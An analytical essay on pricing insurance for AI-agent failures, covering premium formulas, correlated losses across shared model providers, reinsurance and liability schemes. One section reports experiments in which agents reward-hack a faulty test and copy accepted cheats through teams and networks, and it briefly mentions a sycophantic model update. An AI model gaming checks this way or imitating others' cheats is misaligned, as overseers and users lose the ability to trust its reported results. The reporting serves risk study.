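Claims arrive slowly. Courts may take years to decide a case, and out-of-court settlements often leave no public record. Some failures go unnoticed for a long time because an agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results. By the time an insurer has settled the claims caused by the agents in use in a given year, its customers will probably be running different ones.

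Suppose the retailer's provider replaces the underlying model every six months. Each version would cause about ten incidents in 500,000 tasks, which is consistent with an expected harm of two to seven cents per task. The insurer could narrow this range by combining data from several versions, but some of the data would then come from models the retailer no longer uses.

Past claims should remain a fair guide to the size of everyday losses after an agent's model changes, even when they are little help in estimating how often losses will occur. A customer whose refund goes to the wrong account loses the same amount whichever model made the mistake.

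### What public records contain

Public databases of AI incidents could make up for some of the missing claims, but Trout and colleagues know of hardly any that give exact dollar figures for the harm. Most entries come from news reports, so the databases cover many companies but usually lack details of what the system did. Developers have those details for their own systems but seldom share them. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

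Insurers could pool their claims data instead. American law already allows this, and according to Trout and colleagues the main obstacle is that each insurer wants to keep an advantage over its rivals. Major cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView, a company for sharing data, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that secrecy is less valuable in AI because the data goes out of date within months. That seems right, but outdated data also makes a shared database less useful for setting prices, unless insurers contribute to it quickly.

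The best public attempt to measure a trend is an index that Trout and colleagues built from data for 2023 to 2025. They wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile, so they compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use. For incidents, they averaged four series, each set to 1 in its first year:

- reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database
- abuse reports and moderation actions disclosed by OpenAI
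- account bans and abuse reports disclosed by Anthropic
- lawsuits involving generative AI.

The usage index averages the number of people using Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on AI models. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumers. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent.

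Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio after removing each series and each pair of series. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. One odd series is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but this check cannot correct for a bias that most of the series share. The researchers suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. The companies' figures count blocked misuse as well as actual harm, and they rise when a company looks harder for misuse.

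The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and abuse reports grew by a factor of 5.1 while daily messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth.

An insurer could take the index as weak evidence that failures, mostly in chatbots, are becoming less frequent per use. The insurer could not derive the retailer's four cents from the index, because it has no absolute rate and no costs. If the average loss per incident had risen fivefold since 2023, expected harm per unit of use would have stayed about the same. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. They compare a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot with Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google. The solar company says false statements in Google's AI search results lost it contracts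 worth tens of millions of dollars.

### Substitutes for claims

Without enough claims, an insurer has to estimate the size of losses, their frequency and the amount of use from other sources.

To estimate the size of losses, Trout and colleagues suggest starting with similar incidents that did not involve AI, such as data breaches or bad financial advice from a person. This works well for a single wrong refund but less well for a repeated mistake. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy might handle a few dozen refunds before a colleague notices, while the retailer's agent handles about 2,700 tasks a day.

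Testers can red team the agent, which means attacking it to find the worst cases, as AIUC's auditors do. Trout and colleagues write that red teaming bounds the upper end of possible losses, but a failed attack shows only that those testers did not find a way in. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that deliberate searches can miss real failures if testers look in the wrong place, and can also find failures too rare to occur in practice. A limit in the retailer's payment software would be a firmer bound. If the software rejects every refund above $2,000, no single refund can cost more, whatever the agent tries.

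Frequency is harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues propose performance evaluations, in which the agent does realistic practice tasks and testers count the failures. These tests measure the current version of the customer's own agent, with its own instructions and safeguards, whereas a table of past claims would average over many different agents. They also give results sooner than waiting for claims. If a task costs ten cents to run, as in the earlier example, the 150,000 tasks needed to estimate the rate of everyday mistakes would cost $15,000. Testers would also have to invent the customers and check the results, which could cost far more. The 30 million tasks needed to estimate the rate of the leak would cost $3 million to run, more than five times the agent's expected annual harm.

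*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to estimate rare failures with fewer test queries. A small test that only records whether the model fails on each query will usually find no failures. The method instead estimates the probability of a bad response to each query, even when that probability is tiny. It then uses the highest probabilities in the small test to predict the highest probabilities among the far larger number of queries in real use.

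The forecast depends on test queries resembling real ones, and the paper suggests building them from past use or a small trial. The retailer could use its million past conversations. But its worst failure would probably take several steps and depend on what other software allowed, so its probability is harder to estimate than that of a single bad reply. The paper also leaves uncertainty estimates for future work, and an insurer would want those before setting a price.

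Experts can estimate risks that tests can't measure. Trout and colleagues give the example of nuclear insurers, who in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had put the figure at one in 20,000. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, and stood to lose money if their estimate was wrong. Their success is encouraging, but an outsider at the time would have seen two expert estimates that differed by a factor of fifty. If two estimates of how likely the retailer's leak is differed by that much, one could imply 50 cents per task and the other one cent.

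Insurers could rely on model providers' records to measure the amount of use. Trout and colleagues would like providers to share not only token counts but also which model version a customer runs, how often the agent moves money or writes to other systems, and whether the provider's safety filters are on. Summaries of the agent's output could also show that it had taken on a new kind of work, such as financial advice. Trout and colleagues expect insurers and providers to form such partnerships only after a period of frequent, labour-intensive audits.

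### A premium formula, filled in

Trout and colleagues combine these estimates in what they call a schematic formula:

*Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)*

The first three terms give the expected loss, where severity is the cost of an incident and exposure is the amount of use. The system term adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards. The sector term is higher for riskier businesses such as finance. The accumulation term adds a charge for failures that hit many customers at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin raises the price so that the insurer keeps that share of the premium as profit.

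The paper gives no values for these terms, so every number in the table is an assumption. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, and the system term applies the same discount to the retailer. The retail sector counts as average. The 25 per cent margin has to cover the insurer's expenses as well as its profit, because the formula has no separate term for expenses.

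| Term | Value for the invented retailer | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $2,000 | $2,000 per incident |
| Probability | 1 in 50,000 tasks | $0.04 per task |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 tasks a year | $40,000 a year |
| System | 0.75 | $30,000 |
| Sector | 1.0 | $30,000 |
| Accumulation | 1.2 | $36,000 |
| Profit margin | 25 per cent, so divide by 0.75 | $48,000 |

The premium is 4.8 cents per task if the insurer pays for all twenty incidents, including those that customers would not have noticed, and the policy has no deductible.

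The system term can easily count the same safeguards twice. If the figure of 1 in 50,000 comes from tests of the agent with its safeguards on, it already includes their effect, so the discount should be removed and the premium should be $64,000. The term belongs in the formula only when the probability comes from a broader group of agents with weaker safeguards on average.

The formula also uses one severity and one probability, so an insurer has to apply it to each kind of loss and add the results. Including the $5 million leak raises the premium from $48,000 to $648,000. The leak accounts for most of the uncertainty. The retailer's twenty incidents are consistent with a premium of $29,000 to $74,000 for everyday mistakes. If the leak estimate could be five times too high or too low, the total could range from about $170,000 to $3 million.

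A better count of wrong refunds would therefore hardly improve this retailer's price. Restricting the agent to one customer's record at a time would help far more, because the insurer could then rule out the largest leaks without estimating how often they happen.

### Whether test scores predict losses

Trout's employer, AIUC, sells insurance priced partly on test results, so it benefits if insurers and their customers accept test scores as a basis for premiums. The case for using test scores is mostly an analogy with crash tests and security audits. Insurers don't yet know which tests best predict losses, but Trout and colleagues expect the first years of frequent audits to show this.

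An agent's score on a standard test is probably only weakly related to its expected losses. Xu and colleagues note that a pass or fail doesn't show how much money is at stake or whether anyone could claim for a loss. Two agents with the same score can therefore have very different expected losses. Even Xu and colleagues' own score, which uses an agent's recorded actions, only modestly predicted which coding tasks would fail.

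A direct check would score many agents before their policies began and compare the scores with the following year's losses. For everyday mistakes, the study need not be large. Suppose high-scoring agents have half the incident rate of low-scoring ones. The study would need about 70 incidents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and five retailers like the hypothetical one could produce that many in a year. In practice it would need more, because retailers differ in other ways and some incidents go unreported.

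The same study would need about 900 retailers for the $5 million leaks. Insurers may soon learn whether tests predict common mistakes but still have to assume that they predict the rare ones that account for most of the premium.

### What self-driving cars have that agents lack

Self-driving cars raise the same problem, even though their insurers have much better data. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating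 their death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, first published its safety record in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covered 6.1 million miles and acknowledged that this was too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes. Even with no severe crashes over that distance, Waymo could have shown only that the rate was probably below one per two million miles.

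Insurance claims provided clearer evidence sooner than deaths did, because minor crashes are much more common. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers, first over 3.8 million miles and then over 25.3 million. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises the larger study, in which Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These were 88 and 92 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer when the comparison was with newer cars that had driver-assistance features.

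Two injury claims are enough to show that Waymo is safer than human drivers, but too few to set a price. They are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to seven claims over that distance. Human drivers would have had about 25, so even seven would be a reduction of more than 70 per cent. But an insurer pricing injury cover would face a thirtyfold range in expected claims.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not update the study of liability claims. The 95 per cent reduction corresponds to 55 fewer crashes in Waymo's table, which implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A price for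 serious injuries would therefore be based on about three events, even after 270 million miles.

Waymo compiled these figures itself, but independent results are also favourable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind drivers must report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in only one of four cities, Austin. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to other roads.

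Jang asks how much an insurer should rely on each city's own record. The study uses 648 Waymo crashes reported to the federal road safety agency between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. It weights a city's record by *Z = w/(w + K)*, the standard Bühlmann–Straub formula, where *w* is the number of miles and *K* is the random variation within each city's record divided by the real variation between cities. A city's own record therefore counts for more when it covers more miles or when the real differences between cities are larger.

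Phoenix, with the most miles, gets a weight of 0.46. Its own rate is 2.9 crashes per million miles and the overall rate is 5.6, so its estimate is 4.4. Austin gets a weight of only 0.12, so its estimate is 6.1, compared with its own rate of 10.2.

Austin's high crash rate may partly come from an underestimate of its mileage. Jang had no mileage by city for those eleven months, so he divided the total by each city's share of all Waymo miles to December 2025, which gave Austin 7.3 million miles. But Waymo's later figures imply that its cars drove about ten million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone, so the true mileage was probably much higher and the crash rate lower. An insurer could make the same mistake if it used a firm's size to estimate how much the firm uses AI agents.

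Even this much data transfers poorly to a new city. For a hypothetical launch in Boston, Jang's model relies mainly on San Francisco, the most similar city, and gives a 95 per cent range of 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. Its central estimate of 1.2 is lower than the rate in any of the four cities in the study, so an insurer should be wary of using it as a price. Software changes add to the difficulty, because the crashes came from three software versions in under a year and Jang treats each release as a change in the risk.

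Expected harm is harder to estimate for AI agents than for self-driving cars. Miles are fairly comparable across Waymo's cities, while agent tasks can range from a parcel enquiry to a database migration. American regulators require reports of self-driving crashes, but deployers have no general duty to report an agent's mistakes. Insurers also have less evidence of how often humans make the same errors. Decades of police reports and insurance claims show how often human drivers crash, but retailers do not usually publish how often their staff send a refund to the wrong account.

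## Covering failures that hit many deployers at once

An insurer can estimate every customer's expected harm correctly and still run out of money if a thousand customers claim on the same day. A correlated loss hits many policyholders at once from a single cause. The invented retailer's wrong refunds have little to do with other firms' mistakes, so such losses average out over a large group of firms. Losses from a defect in a model that all the firms use don't average out, because the defect affects them all at once.

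### Where shared failures come from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one provider's model can reach every product built on it, even if the flaw comes from a deliberate change. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. An agent using the updated model to decide on refunds could have granted too many during that week.

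Deployers share other suppliers too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 per cent of the cloud computing that agents run on. A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce could have leaked customer data from every agent built with it. One appeal ruling may also cause correlated losses by raising what thousands of deployers owe. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

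The danger is reduced because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build agents keep a backup with another provider. But a backup helps mainly when a model stops working, because software can detect that and switch. If the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, nothing triggers the switch. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could work on nearly all models at once, though none has yet caused a major loss.

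The CrowdStrike outage gives an idea of the possible scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty software update that affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total, according to Microsoft figures reported by Neowin. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The average loss was $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, expected cyber insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the total, because many companies had large deductibles and low policy limits.

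S&P Global reports that CrowdStrike had an estimated 20 per cent of its market. The three largest AI providers average about 27 per cent each. The comparison is rough because a crashed computer stops working, while a faulty agent may keep paying refunds.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

A shared failure can also begin with one agent and spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which agents pass a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail and only a forbidden trick would pass.

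In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

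Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent in networks where they posted warnings.

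These results are a problem for insurers who set prices from test scores. An insurer that tested these agents individually would expect 7 per cent to cheat, but nearly all of them could cheat once they worked as a team, and the claims would then arrive in clusters.

The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. When the networks moved on to another problem, every agent followed the rules. Agents at different companies also rarely read each other's work, so cheating would need a shared resource to spread between deployers. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs spreading through a shared library, but according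 to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the strength of this kind of spread is still unclear.

### Why a larger pool does not help

Suppose the invented retailer is one of 1,000 deployers that use the same model and the same insurer. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a defect in the model causes a $2 million loss at every one of them. The expected loss is $20,000 per deployer, so the insurer collects $20 million a year before loading. It pays nothing for this risk in 99 years out of 100 and owes $2 billion, or 100 years of premiums, in the other. The defect has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing within the first ten years, when the insurer has collected at most $200 million.

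If each deployer instead had a separate 1 per cent chance of losing $2 million, the premium would be the same but the insurer would be much safer. It would expect ten claims a year, and the number would exceed twenty less than once in 500 years, so a fund of $40 million would nearly always be enough.

The general result takes a few lines. Let *q* be the chance of a bad year, in which the shared failure happens. A deployer's loss has mean *m₀* and variance *s₀²* in a normal year, and mean *m₁* and variance *s₁²* in a bad one. Once the type of year is known, the deployers' losses are independent. For a pool of *N* deployers, the variance of the average loss is

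*[(1 − q)s₀² + qs₁²] / N + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²*

The part divided by *N* comes from the luck of individual deployers and shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The rest comes from not knowing which type of year it will be. It does not contain *N*, so adding customers does not change it. Xu and colleagues give the same limit, *q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²*, and conclude that pricing each task accurately cannot replace policy limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public support.

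In the invented case, *q* is 0.01, *m₀* is zero and *m₁* is $2 million. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss, which is the square root of its variance.

| Deployers in the invented pool | If each fails separately | If all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $199,000 | $199,000 |
| 100 | $19,900 | $199,000 |
| 1,000 | $6,300 | $199,000 |
| 100,000 | $630 | $199,000 |

Dividing the deployers among providers helps. If a third of them used each of three models, and the models failed independently, one failure would cost $667 million and the standard deviation would fall to $115,000. But an insurer cannot spread this risk much further when three companies serve most of the market, because the pool is only as large as the number of providers.

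### What a charge per action misses

The shared defect adds $20,000 a year to the retailer's expected harm, or two cents for each of its million tasks. Whether the insurer should collect it per task depends on how the loss arises. One more task does not change the 1 per cent chance that the provider releases a defective model, but it may increase the loss if that happens. If the defect makes agents send refunds to the wrong people until somebody stops them, a busier agent sends more of them, and a charge per payment is about right. If the defect exposes the retailer's whole customer database, the loss is the same after a thousand tasks as after a million, so charging two cents per task would discourage useful work without preventing any harm.

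The retailer can do more about its dependence on the model. Suppose it keeps a second provider's model ready and installs software that halts all refunds when the daily total jumps, and these precautions cut its loss in a bad year from $2 million to $500,000. Its expected annual loss then falls from $20,000 to $5,000, so the precautions are worth up to $15,000 a year. Cutting its annual charge by $15,000 would reward them properly, however many tasks the agent ran.

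An insurer would also have reason to charge more to cover a popular model than an equally reliable but less widely used one, because a failure in the popular model would produce more claims at once. To do that, the insurer has to know which models its customers use. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on the same three providers.

The retailer cannot stop the provider from releasing the defect. Suppose the provider could spend $5 million a year on testing, which would halve the chance of the defect and prevent $10 million of expected harm. It has little financial reason to do so if its customers bear the loss. After the outage, CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, according to a CNN report quoted in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about 1 per cent of the estimated loss to the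 largest American companies alone. CrowdStrike also risked losing customers, but that incentive is weaker when switching is difficult.

Insurers could in theory put the same pressure on providers by charging deployers less for using a safer model. But they would have to distinguish a model with a 1 per cent chance of a serious defect from one with a 0.5 per cent chance, and such failures are too rare for claims records to show the difference.

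In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that developers should pay. Developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and the firms using a model can do less to prevent it as the model becomes more autonomous. Trout would hold developers of the most advanced models liable for events that cause a catastrophe, or easily could have, whether or not the developers were careless. Victims could sue only the developer. The law would cap the liability and require developers to insure against it.

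Trout defends the cap by arguing that insurers would otherwise charge prohibitive premiums, and that developers in practice already pay no more than they can afford. An insured cap well above a developer's assets would therefore increase what victims could collect. Trout also thinks that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, but offers no data for this.

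Trout adds that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risk, which is another reason to charge them in advance.

If developers are the only defendants and the provider must compensate everyone, the retailer loses its reason to keep a backup or install the refund limit. It would probably be better to charge the provider for the failure but leave each deployer with part of its own loss, since the provider controls how likely the defect is and the deployer controls much of the damage.

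### Exclusions, capital and reinsurance

Insurers currently manage correlated AI losses with exclusions and with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. If every policy in the hypothetical pool had a $200,000 limit, the insurer would owe $200 million in a bad year, and the deployers and their customers would bear the other $1.8 billion.

An exclusion leaves the whole loss with deployers, who may not know they are uncovered. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most clients have not checked their policies for AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, added that AI will often be impossible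 to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has an interest in this argument because it makes money by arranging cover, but the difficulty of separating causes is real.

Even a narrow exclusion for failures of the underlying model is hard to apply. Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims adjuster might determine whether the provider's model or the retailer's set-up caused a wrong refund by rerunning the agent's instructions on the bare model and checking the retailer's modifications. The adjuster would need detailed logs to do either.

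An insurer that wants to cover the shared defect in full must have $2 billion available. Premiums supply a little of that, and investors must supply about $1.9 billion. If investors want five percentage points a year more than a safe investment pays, the capital costs $94 million a year, and the premium rises from $20,000 to about $114,000 per deployer. The retailer would then pay 11.4 cents per task for a risk that causes two cents of expected harm. The higher premium has some value because it makes it certain that victims will be paid, but it also gives deployers a strong reason to go without cover. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, higher premiums kept the insurer solvent more often but also drove customers away.

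Reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, lowers the cost of capital. A reinsurer may also cover hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. These are unrelated to a defective AI model and will rarely happen in the same year, so much of the same capital can back all three risks. For a $2 billion loss, reinsurance is probably the best private remedy. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to handle catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain, and consider losses above roughly $50 billion almost privately uninsurable.

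The reinsurer must still find out how much AI risk it has already taken on through silent cover.

### Catastrophe bonds and mutuals

Insurers can also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the full amount in advance and a trust holds it. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise, the investors get it back with more interest than an ordinary bond pays.

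The bonds are expensive because the money is certain to be there. At the same five percentage points, a $2 billion bond would cost $100 million a year to cover an expected loss of $20 million. Trout and colleagues put catastrophe bonds at about 0.5 per cent of the cyber market. Some researchers hope that trading in these bonds would reveal how investors judge the risk, but investors know much less than developers do, so somebody would first have to assess the risk at considerable cost. The bond also needs a clear trigger, and a defect in a model is harder to define than a hurricane's wind speed.

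Trout favours a single specialised insurer that would cover a few large AI developers for catastrophes and leave routine losses to others. Ideally, it would be a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters and so would want them to be careful.

American nuclear operators offer a precedent. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety practices. Trout recounts that when one utility did not act on this body's warnings, the body sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of two top executives.

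AI developers would find this harder. There are few of them, so a mutual could not spread a loss over a hundred members. They also compete directly for customers, which utilities mostly do not, and a developer might not want inspectors paid by its rivals in its offices. Trout accepts that developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer on their own and thinks a government would have to require the cover.

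### The layers of American nuclear insurance

The current Price-Anderson Act combines several of these remedies. It covers the cost of an accident in layers, each of which pays only after the one below it has run out.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, from premiums the operator pays every year | $500 million per site |
| Industry | All large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor |
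| Anything beyond | The government, if it chooses to | No fixed amount |

The policy that American Nuclear Insurers sells for the private layer has a single $500 million limit for the lifetime of a site. If damage to the public exceeds that, the law divides the excess equally among all commercial reactors of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). There are 95 such reactors, each liable for up to $158 million, so the industry layer comes to about $15 billion. The American Nuclear Society notes that operators would pay in annual instalments, which makes the bill easier to bear. The law caps operators' liability at the total of these two layers.

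Operators pay nothing into the industry layer until an accident happens, so nobody has to keep $15 billion idle. This avoids most of the capital cost that makes full cover so expensive in the invented case. It also gives every operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. But the operator that caused the accident pays no more into this layer than the others, so its share gives it only a weak reason to be careful.

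The industry layer works because an accident at one plant normally leaves the others running and able to pay. The 1,000 hypothetical deployers could not use the same arrangement, because the shared defect would hit all of them at once. If each lost $2 million, splitting the $2 billion total equally would leave each firm paying for its own loss.

Model providers could copy this arrangement more easily. Suppose a defective model caused $2 billion in damage. Private insurers would cover the first $500 million, and three providers would each owe up to $500 million for the rest. Two of the three would still be selling a working model. The arrangement would break down if a flaw affected all three providers' models, or if one failure made customers abandon AI agents altogether.

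A government backstop covers what the private layers cannot. Because a government can borrow after a disaster, it doesn't have to keep $2 billion ready and could charge each hypothetical deployer close to the $20,000 expected loss. Trout and colleagues also cite the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Airlines stopped flying and major building projects halted because they could not get the required insurance. The federal government intervened and later agreed to share future terrorism losses.

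A backstop can turn into a subsidy. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism programme as one, and cite evidence that it made the people it protects less careful. A government that promises to cover losses without charging for it moves the cost of the harm from deployers to taxpayers. Refusing to promise may not avoid this, since most governments would find it hard to leave the victims of a major disaster without help.

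### A fee before training or damages after a near miss

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for any private insurer and charge them a fee for each training run. Developers would have to join if they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for how efficiently they used it. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are in a regular survey.

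Developers have a reason to play down the risk. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose the question is whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a particular disaster. If 30 per cent of experts answer yes but respondents had predicted only 15 per cent, each yes earns a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly common. This holds only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest too. Trout would therefore ensure that most respondents were independent experts, and might exclude a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

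The method encourages experts to give their real opinions, but the survey will reproduce any mistake that most of them share. The fee also depends heavily on computing power, and Trout's sample question covers only that. If the survey did not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, the fee would have much the same fault as the old nuclear fee that Trout criticises, which was based on power output. A developer that had paid for a training run could also deploy a million more agents at no extra charge.

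In Trout's account, law professor Gabriel Weil would instead have courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that is correlated with an uninsurable one. After a near miss, the developer would then pay something for the disaster that did not happen.

If a developer's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster that the developer could never pay for, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If the model also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a near miss with the same cause, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages for each near miss for the developer to expect to pay that amount. In general, if the disaster has probability *r* and size *H*, and the near miss has probability *m*, the extra damages are *rH/m*.

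Weil's approach rewards care more directly than a fee on computing power, because a developer that prevents near misses owes nothing. Trout raises four objections to it. American constitutional law may not allow damages of this kind. Courts may find few harms that reliably correlate with disasters. Juries would estimate the risk erratically. The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

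The proposal would also give developers, who are already reluctant to publicise near misses, a new reason to hide them. It conflicts with private insurance as well, because limiting punitive damages is one way to make a liability easier to insure.

Both proposals depend on the same unknown number, the expected harm from a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance of disaster in the hypothetical case were ten times higher, the right damages would be $1 billion per near miss, and the right fee would also rise tenfold. A survey of experts would probably give more consistent estimates than a series of juries, and every developer would pay before any harm was done. Trout's fee therefore seems more practical, provided that the survey covers each developer's precautions as well as the size of its models.

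### Losses that leave nobody to pay

Insurers charge for losses they expect to pay. An insurer has no reason to charge for a disaster that would destroy it along with the courts and the banks, because it would never pay the claims. If the disaster killed everybody, there would also be no one left to compensate. A small shop with $100,000 in assets is judgment-proof against a $1 million claim because it can't pay, and Trout points out that governments are likewise judgment-proof against human extinction.

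Insurance might still help indirectly. Trout and colleagues suggest that covering smaller disasters may help control the largest ones, because insurers would then pay to study and prevent the causes they share.

A fee paid in advance can also deter a developer, since it does not depend on anyone surviving to collect damages. But the amount is hard to set. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would call for a fee of $80 billion a year, which would amount to a ban for most developers. An expert who put the chance at one in a billion would set the fee at $80 million, and no record of claims could show which estimate was closer.

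## Keeping insured deployers careful

Capital and reinsurance help an insurer pay claims but give deployers no reason to prevent them. Suppose the invented retailer could buy software that compares each refund with the original order and blocks any mismatch. It costs $15,000 a year and would halve the twenty yearly incidents, preventing $20,000 of harm. The retailer ought to buy the software, but whether it does depends on its insurance. The table assumes every customer who loses money makes a successful claim and leaves out the insurer's loading.

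| The invented retailer's position | Yearly cost without the software | Yearly cost with it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance | $40,000 | $35,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $40,000 | $55,000 | No |
| Full cover at four cents per task | $40,000 | $55,000 | No |
| Full cover, 25 per cent discount for the software | $40,000 | $45,000 | No |
| Full cover, premium falls by $20,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 | Yes |

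If a retailer has full cover at a fixed premium and buys software to make its AI agent safer, the retailer pays the whole cost and the insurer gets the whole benefit. The retailer therefore has little financial reason to buy the software, a problem known as moral hazard. A charge of four cents per task leads the retailer to drop tasks worth less than that, but it doesn't make the remaining tasks safer.

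The retailer buys the software only if the discount exceeds 37.5 per cent of the premium. Cyber insurers' best discounts, about 25 per cent, would be too small. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports, and a discount that large would be just enough.

A deployer will generally buy a safeguard that costs less than it saves in premiums and in losses the deployer pays itself. If some victims never claim, the harm to them affects neither saving, so even an insurer that priced claims perfectly would offer too small a discount for the safeguard.

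### When insurance can reduce harm

In Trout's December 2025 framework, insurance reduces harm only if insurers prevent more losses than the cover causes by making policyholders less careful. That can happen only if policyholders took too little care before they were insured. The retailer in the table buys the software even without insurance, so an insurer can at best restore the incentive to buy it that its policy removed.

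The invented small shop, by contrast, can't pay for the harm it might cause, so it skips a worthwhile safeguard that compulsory insurance could persuade it to buy. Trout lists other reasons firms may be too careless, including competition for customers, hope of a government bailout, and founders' overconfidence about rare disasters.

These distortions determine how much good insurance could do. How much it actually does depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market:

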